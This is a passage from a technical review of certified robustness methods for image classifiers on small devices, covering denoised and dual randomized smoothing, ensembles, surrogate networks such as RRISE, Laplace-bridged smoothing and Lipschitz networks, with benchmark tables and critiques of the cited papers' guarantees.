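where ε is the noise in units of σ and ε̂ is the denoiser's estimate of it. Any mistake in the estimate stays in the picture, and the classifier never saw such leftovers in training. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, adjust the noise during training so that the leftovers mislead the classifier as much as possible, and train the classifier on the results.

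The following table compares their ImageNet results with the best that Sun and colleagues report for a ResNet-50 without a denoiser, choosing the best σ and training method at each radius. The third row is a standard denoiser that Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025), in *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, used as a baseline:

| Base classifier | Parameters | Passes | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
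| ResNet-50, noise only | 26 million | 100,000 | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| ResNet-50, best training | 26 million | 100,000 | 56% | 44% | 38% | 27% |
| Standard denoiser and classifier | 857 million | 10,000 | 64% | 52% | 35% | 24% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues | 639 million | 10,000 | 74% | 64% | 56% | 40% |

The last row comes from only 100 test images, so each figure could easily be off by five percentage points. Even so, the lead over ResNet-50 at the three smaller radii is too large to be due to chance.

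These radii do not carry over to smaller networks on a small device, because each one is calculated from the p_A of that particular pair of networks. A smaller denoiser would estimate the noise less accurately and leave more errors in the picture, making the votes less steady. The full pair would need about 640 megabytes for its 639 million parameters, even at 8 bits per weight, and would also be too slow. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds per image on a server GPU with batches of 32. At that speed, 10,000 passes take about eight minutes if the figure is for a whole batch, which seems more likely, or over four hours if it is for each noisy copy.

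The CIFAR-10 version is smaller, with a 50-million-parameter denoiser and an 87-million-parameter classifier. Sun, Mao and Vechev measured 14 seconds for 10,000 passes on an RTX 4090, or 1.4 milliseconds each. A ResNet-110 pass takes 0.15 milliseconds on the older RTX 2080 Ti. If the same ratio held on the iPhone 11, the denoiser and classifier would take almost five minutes for 1,000 passes.

The denoiser brings no benefit for small images at small radii. With the denoiser, Hedayatnia and colleagues certified 69.6% of CIFAR-10 images at a radius of 0.25 and 62.8% at 0.5. They list 74.9% and 63.4% for adversarial training without a denoiser, though those figures probably rely on extra training images. At a radius of 1.0, the certified share is higher with the denoiser, at 46.6% compared with 39.6%.

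Dual randomized smoothing adds another network that chooses σ for each input. This network also chooses by a vote over noisy copies of the input, and the proof stays sound because the final radius is the smaller of the two certified radii. The dual method took 22.6 seconds per image instead of 14.1. It suits applications that need both small and large radii, but a device with one target radius does better with a fixed σ. On ImageNet, the standard denoiser at σ = 0.5 certified more images than the dual method at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5.

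### Ensembles

An ensemble runs several networks on each noisy copy and averages their scores. Networks that differ only in their random starting weights make partly different mistakes under noise, so the average is steadier than any one of them. In a model that Horváth and colleagues fitted to one CIFAR-10 image, going from one network to 50 raised the expected radius by 191%. Running the single network on 50 times as many noisy copies takes the same amount of computation but raised the radius by only 28%, because extra passes measure p_A more precisely but do not increase it. The number of passes matters more when p_A is already close to 1.

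Better training usually raises certified accuracy more than combining several networks does, and with less computation. At σ = 0.5 and a radius of 1.0, ten noise-trained ResNet-110s together certified 29.8% of CIFAR-10 images, compared with 22.0% for one. A single network trained with consistency regularization certified 36.0%, using a tenth of the ensemble's computation per pass. Combining ten such networks raised this to only 38.6%.

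Horváth and colleagues also reduce computation by skipping the last eight of ten networks in a pass if the first two agree on a class. This rule is part of the base classifier, so the guarantee still holds. At σ = 0.25, the ensemble kept 81% of the gain in average radius and ran about three networks per pass instead of ten.

Ensembles of very small networks are more practical for a device. Three noise-trained ResNet-20s together had a larger average certified radius than one ResNet-110, with 47% of its parameters and about half its arithmetic. With consistency regularization, five ResNet-20s were needed to exceed the ResNet-110's radius. A microcontroller can run the networks one after another in the same working memory, so it needs extra storage only for their weights.

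## Can a second network learn the result of the vote?

Every method so far still runs the base classifier on noisy copies of each input. A surrogate is a second network that replaces these runs with a single pass. The developer runs the noisy vote in advance on many training images, then trains the surrogate to predict the vote shares from the clean image. The students in the previous section also learn from another network, but a device still has to run them on noisy copies. With a surrogate, the device calculates a radius from the predicted vote shares, so a certificate takes about as much computation as an ordinary prediction. However, the guarantee is much weaker and does not hold for inputs that an attacker has chosen.

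### Accelerated Smoothing

An early version of the idea used an average instead of a vote. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, retrained an existing network so that a single pass would return its average output under Gaussian noise. Their radius formula applies to the exact average, which the retrained network only approximates. They treated a larger computed radius as a sign of a better approximation, but an overconfident network would also produce larger radii. *Adversarial Boot Camp* (2020) shortened the retraining to one pass through the training data but relied on the same approximation.

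Bhardwaj, Kaushik and Gupta (2024), in *Accelerated Smoothing*, trained a surrogate on the votes themselves. They ran 100,000 noisy passes on every CIFAR-10 training image, which took 180 to 190 hours on a server GPU. Training the surrogate on the resulting vote shares took at most 70 minutes more. To certify a new image, their method works as follows:

1. Run 100 noisy passes of the base classifier and choose a class with PREDICT.
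2. Run the surrogate once on the clean image and multiply its predicted vote shares by 100,000.
3. If the surrogate's top class matches the one from step 1, treat its predicted count as a real one and calculate the Clopper-Pearson limit and the radius. Otherwise abstain.

This took 18 to 25 milliseconds per image on the GPU, compared with 11.5 seconds for the full vote. On a phone, the 100 noisy passes would take most of the time, about half a second on an iPhone 11.

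The certified accuracies at σ = 0.5 look almost as good as those from sampling:

| Method | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | Average radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 noisy passes | 54.9% | 42.7% | 21.9% | 8.0% | 0.524 |
| 100 noisy passes | 44.0% | 30.8% | 0% | 0% | 0.275 |
| Surrogate (ResNet-20) | 52.0% | 43.1% | 22.1% | 5.5% | 0.494 |

However, the surrogate's radii are predictions, and many are too large. The Clopper-Pearson limit in step 3 accounts for chance in a real vote of 100,000 passes, but not for the surrogate's errors in predicting that vote. At σ = 0.5, the ResNet-20 surrogate gave a larger radius than sampling on 22.9% of test images, by 0.205 on average.

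Bhardwaj and colleagues point out that a prediction above the sampled radius could still be correct, because sampling slightly underestimates the true radius. But the underestimate is too small to explain most of the excess. The sampled radius of the affected images averages 0.76, and at that size sampling with 100,000 passes underestimates the true radius by only about 0.01. The error analysis also leaves out every image whose sampled or predicted radius was 0.25 or less, so it misses cases where the surrogate predicts a large radius for an image whose radius is close to zero.

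The method's developers acknowledge that it needs a stronger mathematical basis. Lin and colleagues also describe the method as lacking formal guarantees in their 2026 paper on Laplace-bridged smoothing.

### RRISE: a surrogate with a safety margin

Park and colleagues add a calibration step in their method, RRISE. It measures how much the surrogate overestimates on fresh images and subtracts a safety margin from every later prediction:

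1. Run the base classifier on 10,000 noisy copies of each training image and record the vote shares.
2. Copy the base classifier and retrain its last layer to predict these shares from the clean images.
3. Take M new images as a calibration set. For each one, note the surrogate's class and its predicted probability q. Then run noisy passes of the base classifier and calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower limit on the true probability of that class, with failure level β.
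4. Subtract this limit from q to get the surrogate's overestimate for the image.
5. Sort the M overestimates from smallest to largest. The offset d is the one in position (M + 1)(1 − γ), rounded up, or zero if that value is negative. Here γ is the accepted probability that the overestimate on a new image exceeds d.
6. On the device, run the surrogate once and return its class with the radius σΦ⁻¹(q − d). If q − d is one half or less, abstain.

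Step 2 uses soft labels, which give each class's share of the votes, such as 91% for "cat" and 9% for "dog", instead of a single class. If v is the vote share of each class and q is the surrogate's prediction for it, training minimizes −Σ v log q, which is smallest when the predictions equal the vote shares. Because this expression is linear in v, random errors in the shares cancel out on average.

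As an example with made-up numbers, suppose σ = 0.5, there are 999 calibration images, β = 0.001 and γ = 0.099. On one of these images, the surrogate predicts "cat" with probability 0.95. In the noisy vote, 9,100 of 10,000 passes return "cat", so the lower limit is 0.901 and the overestimate is 0.049. The developer sorts all 999 overestimates and uses the 901st, 0.08, as the offset.

For a new photograph, the surrogate predicts 0.97. Subtracting the offset gives 0.89 and a radius of 0.61. Without the offset, the radius would be 0.94. A prediction of 0.56 would drop to 0.48, so the device would abstain. Even a prediction of 1.00 would give a radius of only 0.70, because the offset caps every radius at σΦ⁻¹(1 − d).

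Park and colleagues prove that, for a new image drawn from the same distribution as the calibration images, the true p_A is at least q − d with probability at least 1 − β − γ, which is 90% in the example. In the proof, they imagine repeating steps 3 and 4 on the new image. The overestimate for that image is equally likely to take any rank among the M + 1 values, so it exceeds the offset d with probability at most γ. The Clopper-Pearson limit is too high with probability at most β. If neither happens, the surrogate's class has a true probability of at least q − d, and p_A is at least as large.

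The device also doesn't need to check separately whether the surrogate and the smoothed classifier agree. If q − d is above one half and neither error has occurred, the surrogate's class has more than half of the votes, so it is the smoothed classifier's answer.

### Results on four datasets

Park and colleagues compared RRISE with 10,000-pass sampling on four datasets, including FashionMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-100 (100 classes), and Tiny ImageNet (200 classes).

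| Dataset and network | σ | Sampling | RRISE | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST, MLP-Mixer-Tiny | 0.25 | 87.63% | 87.44% | 60,000 queries |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.25 | 70.88% | 70.26% | 50,000 |
| CIFAR-100, EfficientNet-B0 | 0.10 | 34.75% | 33.91% | 50,000 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ViT-Tiny | 0.10 | 27.98% | 27.43% | 100,000 |

The percentages are certified accuracy at radius zero, so a certificate with any positive radius counts. The largest gap is 0.84 percentage points. However, both methods used a total failure level of 0.25, which is 250 times the usual 0.001.

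The reported accuracies also seem to be calculated without the offset. The paper gives the same accuracy at every failure level, although a larger offset should push more images below one half. It also lists 17.76% for a version of the Accelerated Smoothing surrogate on CIFAR-100 whose offset of 0.98 is too large to certify any image. The gap of 0.84 points is therefore a poor guide to how many images receive a valid certificate. The problem hardly matters on the first two datasets, where the offset at a failure level of 0.25 is at most 0.02, but on CIFAR-100 the offset at that level is 0.16.

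### Stricter failure levels

The appendix gives the offsets for four failure levels:

| Dataset | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.40 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.16 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.10 | 0.33 | 0.45 | 0.66 |

An offset of 0.5 or more leaves no certificates. This happens at 0.05 and 0.01 on CIFAR-100 and at 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet.

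The paper's separate results for images with a corrected probability between 0.5 and 0.75 give the true certified accuracy for some of the other entries, because every certified image falls in this range when the offset exceeds 0.25. On CIFAR-10 at a failure level of 0.01, 65.3% of images are in the range and the surrogate classifies 84.1% of those correctly, so the certified accuracy is about 55%, not 70.26%. On CIFAR-100 at 0.10, the same calculation gives 24% instead of 33.91%.

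The radii shrink even more than the accuracy. The next table shows the largest radius that each CIFAR-10 offset allows, and how many unanimous noisy passes would certify the same radius at the same failure level:

| Failure level | Largest radius | Noisy passes, all agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.51 | about 70 |
| 0.10 | 0.27 | 16 |
| 0.05 | 0.19 | 13 |
| 0.01 | 0.06 | 10 |

At a failure level of 0.01, ten noisy passes can prove as much about an easy image as the surrogate ever can, so comparing the surrogate with 10,000 passes greatly overstates the saving on these images. Harder images need more noisy passes, but the surrogate often can't certify them at all once the offset is large.

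Park and colleagues did not test a level of 0.001. Splitting that level equally between β and γ would require at least 1,999 calibration images. With exactly 1,999, the offset would be the largest overestimate on any of those images.

The failure level also covers all images, including those on which the device abstains. On CIFAR-100 at a failure level of 0.10, the device certifies 42.8% of images. Up to 10% of all images may have a false certificate, so as many as 23% of the certificates could be false. Sampling's failure level also covers all images, but at α = 0.001 the effect is negligible.

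A better surrogate would need a smaller offset. When Park and colleagues retrained the whole network instead of only its last layer, the offset at a failure level of 0.25 fell from 0.16 to 0.00 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.10 to 0.01 on Tiny ImageNet. They report no results for this version at stricter failure levels.

The starting weights matter too. Starting from random weights raised the CIFAR-100 offset to 0.73. Starting the Accelerated Smoothing surrogate from the base classifier's weights cut its CIFAR-100 offset from 0.98 to 0.42, although Park and colleagues blame the surrogate's poor results on its training objective.

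### Offline cost and break-even

For CIFAR-10, step 1 takes 500 million noisy passes. A large GPU that needs 0.10 to 0.15 milliseconds per pass would finish in 14 to 21 hours. If each certificate would otherwise take 10,000 passes, the surrogate must answer about 50,000 queries, equal to the number of training images, to save as many passes as step 1 used.

The break-even point comes later if the device would otherwise use fewer passes. It is about 500,000 queries compared with 1,000-pass certificates and about 5 million compared with 100-pass certificates. Park and colleagues also report break-even points of 210,000 and 180,000 queries against two adaptive sampling schemes on CIFAR-10, but these figures match looser settings of the schemes than the ones the paper names. With the named settings, they are about 85,000 and 69,000.

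(The paper also counts a training batch of 512 images as if it were one image. Correcting this adds about 20 million passes, or 4% of the total.)

Even 5 million queries may be few for a phone app, because one server does the offline work for every phone. An app with a million users would reach that number after five photographs each. On each device, a single pass replaces a 10,000-pass vote that would take 48 seconds on an iPhone 11 or 29 minutes on a Cortex-M4.

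The developer can also reduce the offline computation. With 500 noisy passes per training image instead of 10,000, RRISE's accuracy and radii on CIFAR-10 hardly changed, and the break-even point against 10,000-pass sampling would fall below 5,000 queries. The same cut did more damage on CIFAR-100, where about half of the certified images had a radius above 0.0875 with 10,000 passes per training image, but none did with 500.

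A developer who compresses the surrogate to 8 bits should calculate the offset with the compressed version.

### What the guarantee means under attack

The RRISE guarantee is an average over images from the same distribution as the calibration set, so it doesn't cover images chosen by an attacker. An attacker who has extracted the surrogate's weights can search for an image on which the surrogate is confidently wrong. The usual gradient attacks work for this search because the surrogate is an ordinary network that runs on images without added noise.

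Suppose a photograph of a stop sign has a true p_A of 0.95 at σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.82. An attacker changes the photograph by 0.3, choosing the change so that the surrogate predicts "speed limit" with probability 0.98. The smoothed classifier still returns "stop sign", with a probability of at least 0.85. But after subtracting an offset of 0.08 from the surrogate's prediction, the device returns the wrong class, "speed limit", with an incorrect radius of 0.64.

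Even a correct certificate for the original photograph doesn't prevent this. It guarantees that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer everywhere within 0.82 of the photograph, but the device returns the surrogate's answer. The proof connects the two answers only at the image for which the developer's guarantee was calculated, and only with the stated probability.

Sampling gives a different kind of guarantee because its failure probability comes from the noise. The guarantee holds for any input fixed before the device draws that noise, even one that an attacker chose. A surrogate uses no noise on the device, so an input that fools it on the attacker's computer will fool it every time on every phone with the same version of the app.

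A larger offset does not solve the problem. If an attacker can make the surrogate predict a wrong class with probability close to 1, an offset that covers this error must be at least one half, which rules out every certificate.

Park and colleagues tested only unaltered images, so their results don't show how easy such attacks are. Campbell and colleagues tested their one-pass network against a standard gradient attack. On CIFAR-10, the attack needed a median change of 0.77 to mislead it, compared with 0.71 for an undefended network. On ImageNet, the figures were 2.29 and 1.03. Learning the average under noise can therefore make a network harder to attack, but the benefit varies in size and isn't guaranteed.

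This is a known weakness of conformal prediction, the family of methods that includes RRISE's calibration. These methods usually return a set of classes that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, called the coverage. *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate* (2025) reports that imperceptible changes to the test images can drastically reduce coverage. *Robust Conformal Intrusion Detection via Traffic-Aware Calibration and Attack-Orbit Invariance* (2026) shows that coverage can fall arbitrarily far below the stated level, even to zero.

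One partial remedy is to calibrate on attacked inputs. *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (Qian and Xing, 2025) reports that this can keep coverage close to its target over a range of attack strengths. For a surrogate, the developer would attack the calibration images before measuring the overestimates. The offset would then cover similar attacks, but a better attack could still defeat it.

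*One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) keeps a guarantee under attack with a single noisy pass. It uses the smoothing theorem to bound how much an attacker can lower the average coverage, which is how often the prediction set contains the correct class, then calibrates to a higher coverage to compensate. With Gaussian noise, an attacker who changes each input by 0.5σ can lower average coverage from 96.3% to 90% at worst. The noise has to be fresh, because an attacker who knows it can break the guarantee. This method could run on almost any device, but its guarantee holds only on average, and it does not give a radius for a particular input.

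### When the weaker guarantee is enough

A surrogate's radius can be useful when nobody is choosing inputs to fool the network. A factory camera that sorts parts on a conveyor belt could use it to flag parts whose classification might change with slight blur or sensor noise. A false certificate would be an occasional measurement error, and the developer could choose the failure level according to how serious such errors are.

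Even without an attacker, the inputs have to resemble the calibration images. Park and colleagues warn that a developer may need to monitor the inputs or recalibrate when they change, for example after a change of camera. Recalibration needs no labels, because it only compares the surrogate's predictions with the base classifier's votes. Recalibrating with 1,000 images and 1,000 noisy passes per image would take an iPhone 11 about 80 minutes at the earlier speed, and the phone could do this while charging. The phone would also have to store the base classifier, but if the developer retrained only the last layer, the two networks could share all the others.

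When attacks are possible, the surrogate can still help plan a real certificate by choosing the candidate class, in place of the pilot sample, and estimating how many noisy passes the target radius will need. Both choices depend only on the clean input, so the device can make them before drawing any noise, which keeps the Clopper-Pearson limit from the vote valid. For a 100-pass certificate, replacing a 100-pass pilot with one surrogate pass cuts the computation almost in half. An attacker who fools the surrogate can waste passes or cause an abstention, but can't raise the probability of a false certificate above α.

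## Can a certificate be calculated without sampling?

A noisy vote indirectly measures how far changes to the input can move a network's outputs. A device that could calculate this directly would need no noisy passes. Exact calculations exist for networks built or trained for the purpose. For ordinary networks, Laplace-bridged smoothing calculates an approximation up to 494 times as fast as a 100,000-pass vote, but the radii it returns are not valid certificates.

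### Laplace-bridged smoothing

Lin and colleagues proposed this method in 2026 for networks trained without noise. It estimates how noise on the input would spread through to the class scores:

1. Run the network once on the clean image. Also calculate the Jacobian, which lists how fast each feature in the second-to-last layer changes with each input value.
2. Treat the network as linear, so that the features keep changing at these rates however large the noise is. Gaussian noise on the input then gives Gaussian variation in the class scores, centred on the clean scores. Add some variation for uncertainty about the last layer's weights.
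3. Convert the result into a Dirichlet distribution, whose random draws are sets of class probabilities that add up to 1. With three classes and parameters 8, 1 and 1, for example, the draws average 80%, 10% and 10%. Larger parameters in the same proportions would make them vary less.
4. Draw 100,000 sets of probabilities and count how often the leading class has the highest one.
5. Calculate a Clopper-Pearson lower limit from this count and use it as p_A in the usual radius formula.

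The conversion in step 3, called the Laplace bridge, has a simple formula. With K classes, a mean score μₖ for class k and a variance vₖ, the Dirichlet parameter for that class is

aₖ = (1/vₖ) · (1 − 2/K + (e^μₖ/K²) · Σⱼ e^−μⱼ)

The draws in step 4 involve only ten numbers each on CIFAR-10, so they take far less time than running the network. These are the times per image, next to those for plain sampling:

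| Device and network | 100,000 noisy passes | Laplace-bridged | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jetson Orin Nano, ResNet-110 | 91.8 s | 2.8 s | 33 |
| Jetson Orin Nano, SqueezeNet | 33.3 s | 1.2 s | 28 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, SqueezeNet | 690.9 s | 1.4 s | 494 |
| Raspberry Pi 4, ShuffleNet | 240.2 s | 0.9 s | 267 |

The speedups would be much smaller if the comparison used a modest number of samples. In 1.4 seconds, the Raspberry Pi could run about 200 noisy passes of SqueezeNet, and a unanimous vote would certify a radius of 1.83σ. In 2.8 seconds, the Jetson could run about 3,000 passes of ResNet-110, and a unanimous vote would certify 2.83σ.

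The Jacobian also makes the method harder to use on a phone. It requires a gradient calculation, which a model exported only for inference normally leaves out, so the developer would have to export that calculation too. Both boards ran PyTorch, a full training framework that can calculate gradients.

### Why these radii are not certificates

The method of Lin and colleagues does not preserve the formal guarantee of randomized smoothing, although they state that it does. It uses the same radius formula, which would be valid with a true lower limit on p_A. But the Clopper-Pearson limit in step 5 covers only the draws from the Dirichlet distribution, so it does not bound how often the real network would return the class on noisy images. Taking more draws does not correct this, because it only makes the estimate for the Dirichlet distribution more precise.

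The paper's error theorem does not close this gap. It bounds the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the Gaussian model of the scores and the Dirichlet distribution by a constant times the size of the score variation, plus smaller terms. It therefore covers only step 3 and leaves out the error from treating the network as linear. The paper also gives no value for the constant, so a device cannot subtract the error from p_A. With a divergence of only 0.01, a probability of 0.99 under the Dirichlet distribution could be as low as 0.973 under the Gaussian model, which would reduce the radius from 2.33σ to 1.93σ.

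The proof also has a gap. It relies on Dirichlet parameters that match both the average and the full covariance of the class probabilities, but ten parameters cannot do this in general. The algorithm uses a different formula for its parameters than the proof does.

The paper's own CIFAR-10 results show how large the total error is. These are certified accuracies for a ResNet-110 at σ = 0.5:

| Training and method | r = 0 | r = 0.25 | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 |
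|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without noise, 100,000 noisy passes | 8.4% | 4.8% | 0.8% | 0.0% |
| With noise, 100,000 noisy passes | 63.4% | 51.8% | 41.4% | 21.8% |
| Without noise, Laplace-bridged | 85.4% | 83.4% | 81.1% | 75.2% |

The first and last rows cannot both describe the same smoothed classifier. With 100,000 passes, CERTIFY abstains only if p_A is below about 0.505, so the first row shows that the correct class wins a clear majority of noisy passes on only 8.4% of images. In the last row, that share is 85.4%. Sampling counts the network's actual predictions and errs on about one image in a thousand, so the Laplace-bridged result must be wrong for about 77% of all images, or nine in ten of those it certifies with the correct class. At a radius of 1.0, the Laplace-bridged method puts p_A at 0.977 or higher for three quarters of the images, while sampling does so for none.

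A method that could certify an existing network would be valuable, because noise training takes extra work and lowers accuracy on clean images. Lin and colleagues argue that their approximation is accurate when the scores vary little, and that most certifiable inputs meet this condition. This could be true for very weak noise, over which a network may behave almost linearly. But the linear approximation assumes small noise, and at σ = 0.5 the noise on a CIFAR-10 image has a typical length of 28.

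If the Laplace-bridged method measured the real vote, training with noise should also raise its result. Such training raised the sampled result from 8.4% to 63.4% but slightly lowered the Laplace-bridged one. The paper's explanation is that noise training brings the class scores closer together and makes them more variable, which takes them out of the range where the approximation works best. That explanation is plausible, but it means the method is least accurate on the noise-trained networks that smoothing needs.

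The calculation may still be useful for quickly estimating which inputs are fragile, like a surrogate's prediction. A device that needs a guarantee would then have to run the actual vote over noisy samples.

### From the slope at one point to a limit everywhere

With two classes, the linear approximation reduces to a simple formula. Suppose the leading class is ahead by a score of m, and a small change to the image can reduce this lead at a rate of at most g per unit of distance. If the network were linear, the lead on a noisy copy would follow a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation gσ. The leading class would then win with probability Φ(m/gσ), so the radius would be

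σΦ⁻¹(Φ(m/gσ)) = m/g

The noise level cancels out, leaving the distance at which the lead would reach zero if it kept falling at its initial rate. This leaves out the uncertainty about the weights and the Dirichlet step. In a real network the rate can rise sharply a short distance from the input, so a valid certificate has to divide the lead by the highest rate anywhere.

A Lipschitz network has a known limit on this rate. Its Lipschitz constant L is a number such that moving the input by a distance d moves the list of class scores by at most L·d. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on these networks, give the resulting radius:

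R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

The √2 comes from the attacker's best strategy. If the scores can move by a total distance of s, the attacker closes the gap most efficiently by lowering the first score by s/√2 and raising the second by the same amount, which reduces the gap by √2·s. With s = L·d, the gap closes completely at d = R and no sooner.

Suppose a network with L = 1 gives "cat" a score of 0.62 and "dog" a score of 0.28. The margin is 0.34, so the certified radius is 0.34/1.41, or 0.24. The device needs one forward pass, one subtraction and one multiplication.

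A large margin gives no certificate unless L is known. Brau and colleagues describe an ordinary ResNet-56 whose margin on one CIFAR-10 image is 10.2, thirty times as large, but an attacker can reduce it to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so this network's L must be at least 100.

Randomized smoothing also limits how fast a classifier's output can change. Brau and colleagues explain that Φ⁻¹ of a class's true vote share changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance, whatever the base classifier. Smoothing therefore gives any network a known Lipschitz constant, but the device can only estimate the vote share by sampling.

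### Layers with a limited slope

A network's L is at most the product of its layers' constants. For a layer that multiplies its input by a weight matrix, the constant is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. If no layer has a constant above 1, L is at most 1. Most designs therefore use orthogonal matrices, which rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. The usual activation function, which replaces negative values with zero, also has a constant of 1.

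Developers can enforce the limit in several ways, and the choice affects how much computation the device must do. Adding a penalty to the training objective is simple, but it only brings the matrices close to orthogonal, so it doesn't strictly enforce the limit. Another approach calculates each matrix from unrestricted parameters, using a formula whose result always meets the limit. The developer can do this calculation once and store the finished weights. A pass then takes the same amount of computation as in an ordinary network of the same size.

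Some designs lose this advantage. The SOC layer recalculates part of a series for every input, and layers that work on image frequencies need a Fourier transform and its inverse at every pass. Ordinary attention layers, the main component of transformers, have no finite Lipschitz constant.

The best recent results come from *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), a network designed around simple operations. It replaces convolutions with orthogonal matrices and shifts that move some features by one position, and its activation takes the absolute value of some features. These operations preserve distances or at least never increase them, and most processors can do them efficiently.

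### Accuracy at equal radii

Papers on Lipschitz networks usually report certified accuracy at 36/255, 72/255 and 108/255, which are ℓ2 radii of 0.14, 0.28 and 0.42. The first row below estimates the same values for smoothing, by interpolating between the CIFAR-10 results of Cohen and colleagues and taking the best σ at each radius. The others are measurements that Hu and colleagues report:

| Classifier | Parameters | Passes | r = 0.14 | r = 0.28 | r = 0.42 |
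|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothed ResNet-110, noise training | 1.7 million | 100,000 | 70% | 59% | 48% |
| LOT-20 (2022) | 18 million | 1 | 64.3% | 49.5% | 36.3% |
| BRONet (2025) | 68 million | 1 | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, small | 64 million | 1 | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, large, with generated training images | 512 million | 1 | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

The small LipNeXt roughly matches plain smoothing at these radii with a single pass, but better-trained smoothed networks outperform LipNeXt at the largest radius, 0.42. The RegNetX student of Vaishnavi and colleagues certified 59.4% of images at a radius of 0.5, so it certifies at least as many at 0.42. That is more than the 512-million-parameter LipNeXt certifies, even though that LipNeXt was trained on extra images.

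The gap is wider on ImageNet. At a radius of 1.0, a LipNeXt with two billion parameters certifies 22.4% of photographs, compared with 37% for a smoothed ResNet-50 with plain noise training and 44% with the best training. Another LipNeXt of the same size certifies 41.2% at a radius of 0.14, while Cohen and colleagues certified 49% with smoothing at the much larger radius of 0.5. Hu and colleagues had to train a separate LipNeXt for each radius, much as smoothing needs a separate network for each σ. The network trained for radius 1.0 has a plain accuracy of only 41.0%, compared with 57.0% for the one trained for 0.14.

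Hu and colleagues object to smoothing because even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for some security uses, and they say that lowering it takes far more passes. They overstate the increase in passes. With a unanimous vote, lowering the allowed rate, α, from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the passes, from 301 to 601 for a radius of 2σ. A Lipschitz certificate does have other practical advantages, since it needs no random numbers, takes the same time for every input, and gives an attacker no way to drain the battery by forcing extra passes.

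### What one pass costs on a small device

A single pass of a large network can take as much computation as many passes of a small one. The small LipNeXt uses each of its 64 million weights in a multiplication at every position of its feature grid. Even with a coarse grid of 8 by 8 positions, that is about 4 billion multiplications, the same number as in 100 passes of ResNet-20 or 16 passes of ResNet-110.

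Smoothing also needs few passes at such small radii. With σ = 0.25, a unanimous vote certifies a radius of 0.14 after 21 passes and 0.42 after 150. A smoothed ResNet-20 could therefore certify an easy image at the smallest radius with less arithmetic than the small LipNeXt, although it would certify fewer images overall. Comparing against 100,000 passes only makes sense for radii near 4σ, where Lipschitz networks certify very little.

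Memory is the bigger obstacle on a microcontroller. At 8 bits per weight, the small LipNeXt takes up 64 megabytes, which fits easily on a phone but is about 15 times the internal memory of the STM32N6. Every Lipschitz network Hu and colleagues compare has at least 18 million parameters, while ResNet-20 has about 0.27 million. No one seems to have published timings of a Lipschitz network on a phone or microcontroller, or certified accuracies for one small enough to fit on a microcontroller.

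### Rounding in Lipschitz certificates

The radius formula assumes exact arithmetic and a correct value of L. The power method, a common way to calculate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below. If the developer stops it early, L comes out too small and every radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe an attack that exploited similar flaws in one published certifier. The certifier certified 98.42% of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although nearly all of them had adversarial examples within that distance. Gram iteration avoids underestimating the constant by approaching it from above.

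Small errors in the layers also multiply. LipNeXt trains its matrices with approximate, low-precision updates and corrects them once per pass through the training data. If each of the 64 matrices in the small version stretched its input by 0.1% too much, L could be as high as 1.066, which would make the true radii 6% smaller. A developer should therefore calculate L from the finished weights the device will use.

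The certificate must also account for rounding during the forward pass. Rounded outputs change in jumps, so a network running on a real processor has no Lipschitz constant in the strict sense. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, uses the network's Lipschitz constant in exact arithmetic and separately bounds how far the rounded scores can deviate from the exact ones anywhere within the radius. The check takes milliseconds per input. Murray tested it on fully connected networks, so a developer would need to extend it to convolutions.

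By the same reasoning, 8-bit arithmetic would reduce the certified radius. If every score can be off by up to e, the device has to subtract 4e from the measured margin, 2e for the original image and 2e for the altered one. In the example with a margin of 0.34, an error of 0.01 per score reduces the radius from 0.24 to 0.21, and an error of 0.085 reduces it to zero. Smoothing an 8-bit network needs no such correction.

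### Deterministic smoothing for ℓ1 changes

Smoothing can also give an exact certificate if the device can run the model on every possible noisy copy of the input. This is impossible with Gaussian noise, but a suitable form of noise exists for changes measured in the ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes to all input values.

Divide the brightness scale into intervals of width 2λ, and replace each input value with the middle of its interval. Moving the dividing points gives a different version of the image. If an attacker changes one value by t, a dividing point falls between the old and new values for a share t/2λ of the possible positions. Adding this up over all values, a total change of r can affect at most a share r/2λ of the versions. The winning class loses at most this share of the votes and a rival gains at most the same, so the answer cannot change if

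r < λ(2p_A − 1)

The argument still works if a single number moves the dividing points of all the input values together, each from its own fixed starting position. An 8-bit image has brightness steps of 1/255, so there are only 2λ × 255 different versions of the image. With λ = 1, the device can calculate p_A exactly in 510 passes. That would take about 2.4 seconds for ResNet-20 on an iPhone 11, or 88 seconds for the small ResNet on a Cortex-M4.

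The certificate has no failure level, and stopping early needs no statistical correction. Certifying a radius of 0.5, for example, requires the class to get 383 of the 510 votes, so the device can stop once 383 versions agree or 128 disagree. The developer still has to train the network on images altered in this way.

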